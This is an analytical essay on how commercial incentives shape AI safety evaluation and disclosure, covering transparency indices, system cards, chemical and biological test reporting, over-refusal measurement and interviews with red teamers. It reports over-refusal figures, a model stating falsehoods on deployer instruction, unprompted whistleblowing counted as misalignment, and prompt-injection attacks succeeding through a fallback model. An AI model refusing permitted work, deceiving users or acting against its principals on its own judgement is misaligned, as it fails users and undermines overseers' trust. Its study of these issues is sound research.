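Reuel and colleagues found that organisations with nothing to sell reported more than companies on some harms but not others. If commercial interest keeps developers quiet, these organisations should report more. Non-profit developers and companies both averaged 0.56 over the seven impacts, and academic projects averaged 0.77. Non-profits scored 1.33 on energy and emissions, against 0.59 for companies. Companies scored higher than non-profits on sensitive content (0.97 to 0.50) and bias (0.76 to 0.50). All three groups reported almost nothing on labour conditions.

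This roughly fits the idea that commercial pressure shifts reporting towards harms that can embarrass a seller, without reducing the total amount reported. But the evidence is limited, because the sample contains only 12 models from non-profits and eight from academic projects, and only the difference on energy is statistically clear in the regression. Non-profits also have less money for testing, which could explain their lower scores on content and bias.

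*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover training data, computing power, the model itself, risk tests, usage and company policies. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, the index's first year.

Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. Its team replaced 55 of the 100 questions, altered another 36 and made several of them stricter. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores ranged from 14 to 32. Without these four, the average would have been about 49. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted submitted a report on themselves, while in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for six more from public sources, with some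 help from an AI agent. Mistral, which lost 37 points, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024, but not for its 2025 model. Meta's score fell 29 points even though it submitted a report in both years, and OpenAI's fell 14. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's public summary.

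The top three companies in 2025 were IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses. These three and Amazon, which the index also classes as focused on business customers, averaged about 68 points, while the other nine companies averaged about 28. On the five questions about risk, the business-focused companies scored 60% and the others 20%. These results fit the prediction that developers provide evidence when buyers demand it, and they count against the simple view that commercial incentives reduce disclosure.

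But besides having different customers, all four companies submitted their own reports, while only three of the other nine did. Companies that put work into the index score higher. The team showed each company its draft scores and let it clarify or add disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs. Effort doesn't fully explain the difference in scores, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also submitted reports and all ended up in a middle group that averaged 36.

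The highest-scoring companies may also gain less from secrecy than companies at the front of the field, which have more to lose by showing how they trained their models. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computing power come from the most secretive developers. Selling to businesses does not always lead to openness, either. Amazon scored 39, and one company that refused to take part told the team that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on enterprise customers.

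Business-focused companies lead the rest by the most on questions about how they built their models, where they earned about five times as many points. Their lead is less consistent on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI matched AI21 Labs on the risk questions and beat it on questions about mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a risk. Only IBM earned full marks on the risk questions.

Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published results on their models' capabilities at release, but only four published results on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: capability scores help to sell a model, while risk scores can attract lawsuits. Capability tests are also more mature and easier to run, so the difference does not prove a commercial motive. Nine of the companies published a list of the risks they had considered, so at least five identified risks publicly without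 publishing any risk results at release.

User demand seems to have little effect on how much safety content appears in the model cards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. All but two had a model card, and 75% had a section or field about safety. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

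Counting words is a crude method, because a card can mention biological weapons in a disclaimer without reporting any test result. Chae and colleagues note that many safety sections consist of general warnings such as "may generate harmful content". All 500 models are popular, so the study cannot show whether obscure models have worse cards. Still, the result fits the difference between users and buyers, since people who download a free model do not negotiate with its developer and cannot threaten to cancel a contract.

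### Reports on dangerous capabilities

Reuel and colleagues left out tests of whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, which are the tests the largest AI companies write most about. Counting how often developers report such tests would not be very informative, because nearly all major releases from the leading companies in the period had some. The more useful studies check what a reader could learn from a few reports.

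In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin helped write. It covers, among other things, how many questions each test had, how the developer scored the answers, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and all three authors settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

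Of the 23 STREAM checklist items that Reed and colleagues compared across the reports, 16 were met, in full or in part, by at least one company. But even for its best-documented test, OpenAI met only 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so other developers would probably have done worse.

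The gaps can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. But a reader who saw only Google DeepMind's chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

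In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, suggesting no improvement. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. When SecureBio ran the test that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This does not look like concealment, because SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI stated which format it had used.

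Much of the pattern looks more like immature practice than selective disclosure. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no margins of error. A company trying to hide a danger would gain little by omitting human scores that anyone could look up in a published paper. The seven items that no company met are harder to explain this way. They include an example question from the test, full details of how the testers prompted the model, and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusion. A company worried about security can publish a question about weapons with the sensitive parts removed. Neither security nor cost is a good reason to leave out the statement about evidence, but making it commits a company in advance to a result that might delay a release.

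Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes this central to a broader criticism of the same three companies. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not crossed that line. On OpenAI's four published biology tests, o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts on three and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results showed that its models had not crossed the line, or what results would have shown that they had. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions.

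Published scores can also understate what a model can do. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts, a process called elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored one of its models at 0.21, while the independent evaluator METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on a similar test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of cyberattack tests, Meta's model scored 5% when Meta ran them and 100% when other researchers did.

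Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were striking, and companies publish too little to show how typical they are. Weak elicitation can come from a lack of time or skill, and it also lowers scores that a sales team would like to be high. But on a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that wants to release its model has no commercial reason to look for a higher score. Stein-Perlman also accepts that Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, although Meta's tests had not shown this. One reader of the essay defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds by arguing that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is in practice. If so, a high score may not mean much danger, but Anthropic would still need to explain this in its report.

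Once a company accepts that a model may be dangerous, its case for release depends on safeguards, such as refusal training and filters that block harmful answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should then test the model both with and without them. Suppose a model answers 80% of the weapons questions in a test with its safeguards off and 2% with them on. Publishing only the 2% hides how much an attacker could gain by getting round the safeguards or stealing the model, while publishing only the 80% leaves readers unable to tell how well ordinary users are protected.

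The same paper reviews disclosures by leading companies and finds that the companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards, use different methods from one another, and often describe results too vaguely to guide policy. In the Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies listed the mitigations they had trained into their models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on how well those mitigations worked. The paper recommends that the law require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what they tell the public. This would answer the objection that publishing results from tests without safeguards shows attackers which models are worth targeting. It would also leave customers and outside researchers dependent on officials to notice when a company's evidence does not support its claims.

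## Usefulness scores beside harm scores in system cards

A count of published results gives the same weight to a test for hate speech and a test for wrongful refusal, although they protect different people. Hate speech hurts its targets, who may never use the product, while a wrongful refusal hurts the user and the deployer, the company that pays for the service. Four criteria in current safety sections directly serve the deployer: avoiding wrongful refusals, avoiding factual errors, following the deployer's instructions, and resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads.

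### What the current cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. The table lists some of the card's criteria. "API" means the access businesses buy to build their own products.

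| Criterion | Result | Threshold stated | Who is hurt first by a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 0% on the API, 0.34% in Anthropic's chat app | No | Users, deployers |
| Prompt injection | 1.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | No | Users, deployers |
| Factual errors | Slightly worse than Mythos 5, better than other Claude models | No | Users, deployers |
| Single harmful requests | 94.67% handled harmlessly on the API, 99.53% in the chat app | No | Users, outsiders |
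| Malicious coding requests | 90.3% refused | No | Outsiders |
| Online influence campaigns | 29.5 and 28.5 points out of 32 in two scenarios | Yes | Outsiders |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but cannot replace rare experts | Yes | Outsiders |
| Treatment of data workers | A statement of policy, no figures | No | Workers |

Anthropic also reports BBQ scores and a test of political neutrality. The contents list has no heading for energy use.

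The criteria with thresholds all concern large-scale harm to outsiders, which counts against the idea that paying customers decide everything. The law may be part of the reason, since the thresholds for influence campaigns come from a document Anthropic wrote to comply with California and European Union rules. Anthropic runs many detailed tests on customer-facing criteria but names no score on them that would hold back a release. It also names none for ordinary harmful requests, and it released Fable 5.1 even though the model did worse on these requests on the API than the four recent Claude models it was compared with.

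A high score can also fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the influence-campaign test, a version of the model with reduced training to refuse ran fake social media accounts in a simulated environment and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had reached the ceiling of the test and because Claude simulated the targets in place of real people. These are sound reasons, and the ordinary version of the model refused the tasks. But if even near-perfect scores can't show that a model has crossed the threshold, the test can only show that a model is below it. Anthropic is building a new test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next version, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have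 triggered the next threshold for biology.

Some of the criteria reflect a view about whose side the model should take when interests conflict. Anthropic counts following a deployer's instruction to deceive users as a fault, and reports that Mythos 5.1 agrees to state low-harm falsehoods more often than recent models did. It also lists unprompted whistleblowing among its measures of misalignment. If a model noticed that the hiring tool was rejecting Black women unfairly and told a journalist, the employer would call that a malfunction, but the applicants might be grateful. The employer would have a good argument, since a model can misread the evidence and accuse innocent people. Even so, counting whistleblowing as misalignment is a judgement about whom the model should serve, and the card presents it as a safety measurement.

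Anthropic discloses one commercial limit on what the card includes. It asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to compare the draft alignment chapter with internal discussions, and told it that the company did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information". Mythos 5's review described the draft as accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but few companies publish this much about what they left out.

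OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has chapters on safe answers to risky requests, resistance to attacks, health, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and alignment. Several alignment tests also matter to customers, such as whether the model respects restrictions and is honest about its coding work. No heading in the first nine chapters mentions bias, privacy or labour conditions. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 had headings for privacy, economic effects and unequal treatment of groups, but none for prompt injection.

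Changes in the product explain part of this. GPT-4 mostly answered questions when it came out, whereas current models read email and run programs, so a hidden instruction can do serious damage. OpenAI may also test for bias under another heading. But new risks don't explain why older ones became less prominent, and the change matches the fall in bias reporting that Reuel and colleagues measured.

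OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) assesses dangerous capabilities straight after its introductory sections. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI released both models, so a Critical rating did not by itself block release.

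Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model than the other two, gives its automated safety scores only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The score for text changed by 0.10 percentage points, but without the absolute scores a reader cannot tell whether the model breaks Google's rules in 1% of these tests or in 30%. Google says in its summary of the results that the new model does better on safety and tone "while keeping unjustified refusals low", so usefulness is part of its safety verdict too. Fortune reported in 2025 that an AI governance expert had criticised an earlier Google card, the six-page one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as "meager" on safety evaluations.

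### How developers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal became a standard criterion after researchers noticed that safety training made models refuse requests because of a single alarming word. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means closing a program. They added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, it warned that the model could be too cautious with harmless requests but gave no rate. A year later, Anthropic reported in the Claude 3 model card that wrongful refusals on XSTest had fallen from about 35% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3 Opus.

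Anthropic now uses two sets of its own prompts, in seven languages and 16 policy areas such as drugs and violence. One set contains harmful requests, and the other contains acceptable requests on the same subjects. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the acceptable requests, and the four other recent Claude models refused between 0.01% and 0.59%. These rates are so low that the test hardly distinguishes the models. It also counts only refusals to engage, so an evasive or half-useful answer could pass.

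The results are more informative about how the API and the chat app differ. In the app, Anthropic adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. With this prompt, the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled harmlessly rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. The gap was wider in longer conversations. On the API, the model responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a margin of error of 14 points, compared with 94% in the app.

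A business customer therefore starts with a model that refuses less and makes more harmful mistakes, and Anthropic encourages that customer to add safety instructions. One can read this as Anthropic giving paying businesses what they want. It is also a sensible division of labour, since a drug-treatment clinic needs different instructions from a public chat app, and Anthropic has further safeguards in production. Users are most exposed when a product's maker never added the instructions. They did not choose this set-up and probably don't know about it.

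Harm and usefulness are sometimes hard to tell apart in the test itself. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give a dose for injection but then described how to make an injection safer, which is advice a nurse at a needle exchange might give. Anthropic graded strictly and marked many such answers as harmful because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

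Paired tests also show how far safety and usefulness conflict. Anthropic gave models in its coding tool 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (90.7% against 83.6%) but helped with fewer of the permitted ones (96.9% against 99.7%). Anthropic described a trade-off of this kind when it compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor. But Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones. A more capable model can be better at telling malicious requests from permitted ones. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both safety and usefulness.

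### Refusals outside the test

Anthropic measured these over-refusal rates without its production classifiers, which check for dangerous requests and also intervene in the finished product. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions. The same model's over-refusal rate on the API is 0.01%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and some of the interventions were correct. But a customer who saw only the 0.01% figure would expect far fewer interruptions than they may get.

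When a classifier triggers, Fable often passes the request to an older, weaker model instead of refusing it, so the customer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the Fable 5.1 release, points out that Anthropic published benchmark scores for Fable and Mythos side by side. Fable lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic disclosed this gap even though it had a commercial reason to hide it.

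The fallback also creates a safety risk. In one prompt-injection test against a strong automated attacker, Anthropic found that about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded in 57% of attempts, always through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and no attack on it succeeded. The classifiers may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the older model. An extra safeguard that scans incoming content cut the success rate to 13%. Still, the fallback softened a measure intended to protect outsiders from cyberattacks so that customers would still get answers, and it left some of those customers more exposed to attack.

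Anthropic has since made its classifiers less strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The number of blocks alone does not show whether more dangerous requests now get through. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported on both usefulness and harm: the Fable 5.1 classifiers blocked far less defensive coding than those of Fable 5, and they still caught all the harmful examples in its test set. It also chose to keep blocking some harmless work because the new model was better at cyberattacks, a choice customers are unlikely to have asked for.

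A company can also ease the conflict by treating customers differently. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A hospital laboratory can then get fewer refusals without the company relaxing its safeguards for everyone. However, a large laboratory can manage the application process more easily than a lone researcher.

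### Two filters

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and can choose between two filters. Filter A stops 95% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. Filter B stops 80% and refuses 0.1%.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,990 | 999 | 8,991 |

Moving from B to A prevents 150 harmful answers but adds 8,991 wrongful refusals, or about 60 for each harmful answer prevented. A is the better filter if a harmful answer does more than 60 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose A to prevent help with a biological weapon, but B is probably better when the harmful answer is a rude joke.

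Averaging the two success rates can hide this. A scores 97 (from 95% and 99%) and B scores about 90 (from 80% and 99.9%), so A looks clearly better, although it wrongly refuses ten times as many people. Which is better also depends on how common harmful requests are, which a test set does not show. If one request in 100 is harmful, A wrongly refuses about six more requests than B for each additional harmful answer it prevents. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it wrongly refuses about 600 more.

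Anthropic's system prompt involves a similar trade-off. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the published rates for Fable 5.1 imply that the prompt causes about 70 extra refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless prompts in the test were all on sensitive subjects and most real requests are not.

The choice also depends on who pays. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $1 in wasted time and a harmful answer does $500 of damage. Filter A then prevents $75,000 of damage for $8,991, and anyone who counted all the costs would choose it. But the company counts only its own costs. Suppose also that it bears the full cost of refusals, because annoyed customers leave, while the people harmed are outsiders who rarely discover which product was involved. If lawsuits and bad publicity bring only 5% of the damage back to the company,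 A saves it $3,750 and costs it $8,991, so it chooses B. It would choose A only if it bore at least 12% of the damage.

Injured customers complain, cancel and perhaps sue. If the company bears half of the damage, A saves it $37,500, so it chooses the stricter filter without any law or ethical commitment. The hiring tool's rejected applicants aren't customers and have no such leverage.

Commercial interest can also make a filter too strict. Suppose the harmful answers are offensive jokes that each do $10 of damage but cost the company $100 in embarrassing headlines. The company then saves $15,000 with A and accepts the 8,991 refusals, although the people the filter protects gain only $1,500. This fits the attention developers give to toxic output. An overly strict filter is even more likely when the refused users pay nothing or have no other product to turn to, because their wasted time then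 costs the company little.

### Whether usefulness belongs in a safety evaluation

The best reason to include over-refusal is that refusals can harm people. Someone who is going to inject a drug tonight is safer with advice than without it, and a programmer who can't get help with a security hole leaves it open to attackers. Refusals can also affect some people more than others, such as those who ask about their own religion or sexuality in words that a filter associates with abuse. Sales departments often aren't worried about these users, so over-refusal isn't purely a commercial criterion.

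Usefulness scores also serve a technical purpose, because a test that contains only harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. In one such test, Anthropic asks models to carry out 112 harmful tasks on a computer. Opus 5 scored 94% and Mythos 5.1 scored 86%. Because the test includes no permitted tasks, the result doesn't show whether Opus 5 judged the tasks better or was just more inclined to refuse. The coding test avoids this weakness by including 61 permitted requests.

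The objection to putting usefulness scores beside harm scores is that customers already have more power over developers than the people harmed do. Customers report wrongful refusals, cancel contracts over them and compare products, and a product manager can see the effect on sales. People harmed by someone else's use of a model usually have no contact with the developer. If the safety section is meant to represent their interests, including customers' interests there counts those interests twice. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on at least one measure with no loss on the other, covers only the two measures it compared. A model can improve on both and get worse on a third that nobody scored, as the multitask model predicts when work on different harms competes for the same staff. Usefulness scores can also drift towards measuring whatever pleases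 users, as happened with the user-approval tests behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the score. Measuring over-refusal makes a harm test more informative. Adding it to the harm score, or presenting fewer refusals as a safety gain, lets improvements for customers offset harm to other people. Developers could avoid most of the problem by publishing the two rates separately for the finished product, estimating how many real requests each affects, and stating who is harmed. They already have much of the information. Anthropic, for example, used samples of real traffic to test its cybersecurity classifiers. Separate rates would still leave out harms that have no score, such as the hiring tool's treatment of employment gaps.

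## What evaluators and developers say in interviews

System cards seldom explain why a developer tests for one harm and ignores another. The people who build and test AI systems sometimes know why, and researchers interviewed about a hundred of them across six recent studies. Each study is small, so the interviews are better evidence of how commercial pressure affects tests than of how often it does.

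### What gets a test paid for

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 to learn the reasons for the gaps they had counted in published reports. One interviewee from a for-profit developer linked testing to product adoption, business metrics and regulation, and also called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

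The remark about bias is the study's strongest evidence of motive because the speaker was describing their own company. Other interviewees were talking about the industry. One said that environmental reports had become scarce because "companies" feared looking bad. Another, who said toxic output gets attention because of its place in corporate risk management, was not among the interviewees labelled as for-profit. Both may be well informed, but they may also be repeating a common opinion.

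A different for-profit interviewee gave a technical reason for the attention to toxic output, saying that people know more about how to measure it, while other social harms are "fairly nebulous". Others mentioned a lack of research staff and the time it takes to design new tests. Such claims need checking too. One interviewee said that there were no evaluations for bias because bias depends so much on context, yet Reuel and colleagues found 465 results on bias from outside evaluators. The interviewee may have meant that none of the existing tests was good enough.

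Some companies test mainly to inform their own decisions, which they can do without publishing anything. One interviewee said that evaluations let a company "make an informed decision based on their risk tolerance".

Deployers have similar reasons to test. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on other companies' models. The practitioners also used evaluations to win continued funding and to meet requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. But many teams did not know what to do with a bad result. If a system that writes up medical consultations reverses a diagnosis, the fault may lie in the instructions, the component that looks up information, or the model, and the teams often could not tell which. A known harm can therefore stay in a product even when everyone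 involved wants to remove it.

Customers can keep a criterion out of an evaluation by not asking for it. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. A data science manager said fairness would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". An AI engineer in telecommunications said the team negotiated with the client over time but did not measure fairness, because its main concern was performance. One of the four who put fairness first said they would extend a deadline if they could not guarantee fairness.

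Only three of the 26 used measures designed for fairness. Eleven relied on general measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a tool can be accurate overall while often misjudging a small group. Suppose the hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants, 40 of whom have gaps in their employment. If it misjudges half of those 40 and only 5% of the rest, it makes 68 mistakes and is still 93% accurate.

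Commercial pressure only partly explains these figures. Several interviewees worked in fields such as wireless communication, optical detection and remote sensing, where a system may make few decisions about people. Others said that their colleagues could not agree on what fairness meant, or that they had too little data on women and people with darker skin. Boufaied and colleagues do not separate these cases from cases where a team had a usable test and chose not to run it.

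For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom. One of them, a senior data analyst, said that companies in sectors such as finance and insurance weigh bias against profit. The decision is usually about which facts about a customer a model may use. Analysts present several options to senior leaders, who choose mainly by their financial targets. In such a company, staff have found the bias and shown it to leaders, but bias isn't a criterion that can block a model's release.

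The analyst's account is one person's, but six of the 15 interviewees described a conflict between fairness and profitability. Six also mentioned a lack of time or resources for bias testing, which was typically informal and depended on someone taking a personal interest. Some interviewees had noticed bias but not acted on it because they expected leaders to resist or because leaders had already dismissed their concerns, so managers in those companies would not have had to suppress a result.

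### When a finding threatens a launch

The timing of a test affects how disruptive a bad result is. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described red teaming that began after the company had built the software, and four described tests just before release. At either stage, a serious finding may mean rebuilding the product and missing the launch date, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find little.

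Two interviewees said that managers had acted on that hope. Companies often set the red team against a blue team, which defends the system. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing his boss "subtly hinted" that his team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. The other had tested weather-prediction software. His team first produced fake disaster reports with entertaining details, which managers thought could promote the product on social media. The team then broke into the system and paused the weather sensors connected to it. The blue team could not fix the weakness, and the furious managers ordered the attacks to stop.

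If the sensors were in public use, the managers may have had a good reason to intervene. That would not explain why several leaders then sent messages hinting that the team's whole approach to testing was unsustainable. Both interviewees were outsourced red teamers. Outsourced testers have no stake in the product they test, but their employer may want another contract from the client.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A company might staff its red team this way to save money or because it thinks the work is easy, but an intern would find it hard to insist on delaying a launch.

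A test can carry more weight when a rule from outside the company requires it. One interviewee tested an app that lets customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. She said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The product director could not waive Apple's standard, so the app had to meet it before release. The tests she described concerned heavy traffic and weak network connections, which mostly affect the app's own users.

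### Where the list of harms comes from

Some red teamers have little say in what they look for. One whom Ren and colleagues interviewed checked comments that a social media company's AI system wrote under users' posts. Managers gave his four-person team a list of keywords to divide up, and the team's discussions did not go beyond those words. Another interviewee, an outside expert on a government chatbot, worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion.

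These lists reflect state control of speech in China more than customers' wishes, so they are weak evidence of commercial influence on the choice of harms. Commercial priorities may still explain why a company doesn't look for harms beyond the list. Searching for them costs money, and the regulator gives no credit for finding them.

Ren and colleagues also asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect. The answers were vague and varied. One person mentioned teenagers and another people who are easily misled, but the tester of the virtual try-on app said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Her answer is what a purely commercial account of testing would predict. A team building an AI therapy service took a broader view of its duties and arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when someone helping to test the service showed signs of distress.

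Commercial pressure may not be the main reason for narrow tests, because people with nothing to sell also seem to narrow theirs. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people, 15 of them PhD students, who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. Twelve had made their own collections, and ten had reused existing ones, usually along with their categories of harm. One chose a collection that earlier papers had used so that he could compare his results with theirs. Another concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed "most important and most straightforward", and gave less attention to false news about celebrities.

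Interviewees who made their own collections also narrowed the range. One team studying stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations, in which a user can hide a harmful purpose. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

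Habit, convenience and the wish to compare results can produce a short list of harms in a university too, so a short list is not in itself evidence of commercial influence. Academics also have their own incentives. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a survey from before the boom in language models in which 77% of a mainly academic sample said they evaluated systems primarily to report results in papers.

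However, companies' choices also shape academic tests. One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to find suspicious prompts, then kept those whose answers Meta's safety classifier marked as harmful. The collection would have missed any harm that neither company's tool was built to detect. If a developer later tested its model on that collection, the result would look like an outside standard, even though companies had helped decide what it covered.

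### Legal duties and written records

Staff who want more testing often point to a legal duty. A data scientist in the 2023 study that described piggybacking had written a checklist on racial bias, which the company rejected several times. The company already required every product team to complete a privacy assessment before launch. With the privacy team's support, the data scientist added the fairness questions to that form and no longer had to persuade people to answer them. The interviewees who used this tactic all worked at companies with more than 25,000 employees. Smaller companies may have no established procedure to build on.

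The same legal duty can also lead a company to do only enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that safety violations are common, regulators are unlikely to single out a company that is not the worst, and the safest company sacrifices customer experience. By this logic, the company should test only enough to stay ahead of its worst competitor. If every company did the same, a regulator that punished only the worst offender would do little to raise the general standard.

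Some of the professionals in Ireland and the UK similarly told McCormack and colleagues that companies tend to do the legal minimum and often treat fines as an acceptable risk. Several thought a ban on the offending activity would work better because it would reduce profits more. Many of them were also unsure what the AI Act required, so some of the minimal compliance they saw may have come from confusion.

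McCormack and colleagues heard that employees' bonuses often depended on company goals such as certifying a system, which rewarded employees for assessing it in a way that would pass. External auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. This lets the company correct factual errors, but a problem can also disappear before anyone records it. Two of the 15 interviewees said that auditors were under financial pressure to approve compliance. Their examples concerned ISO 27001, an information security standard, and may not apply to tests of AI models.

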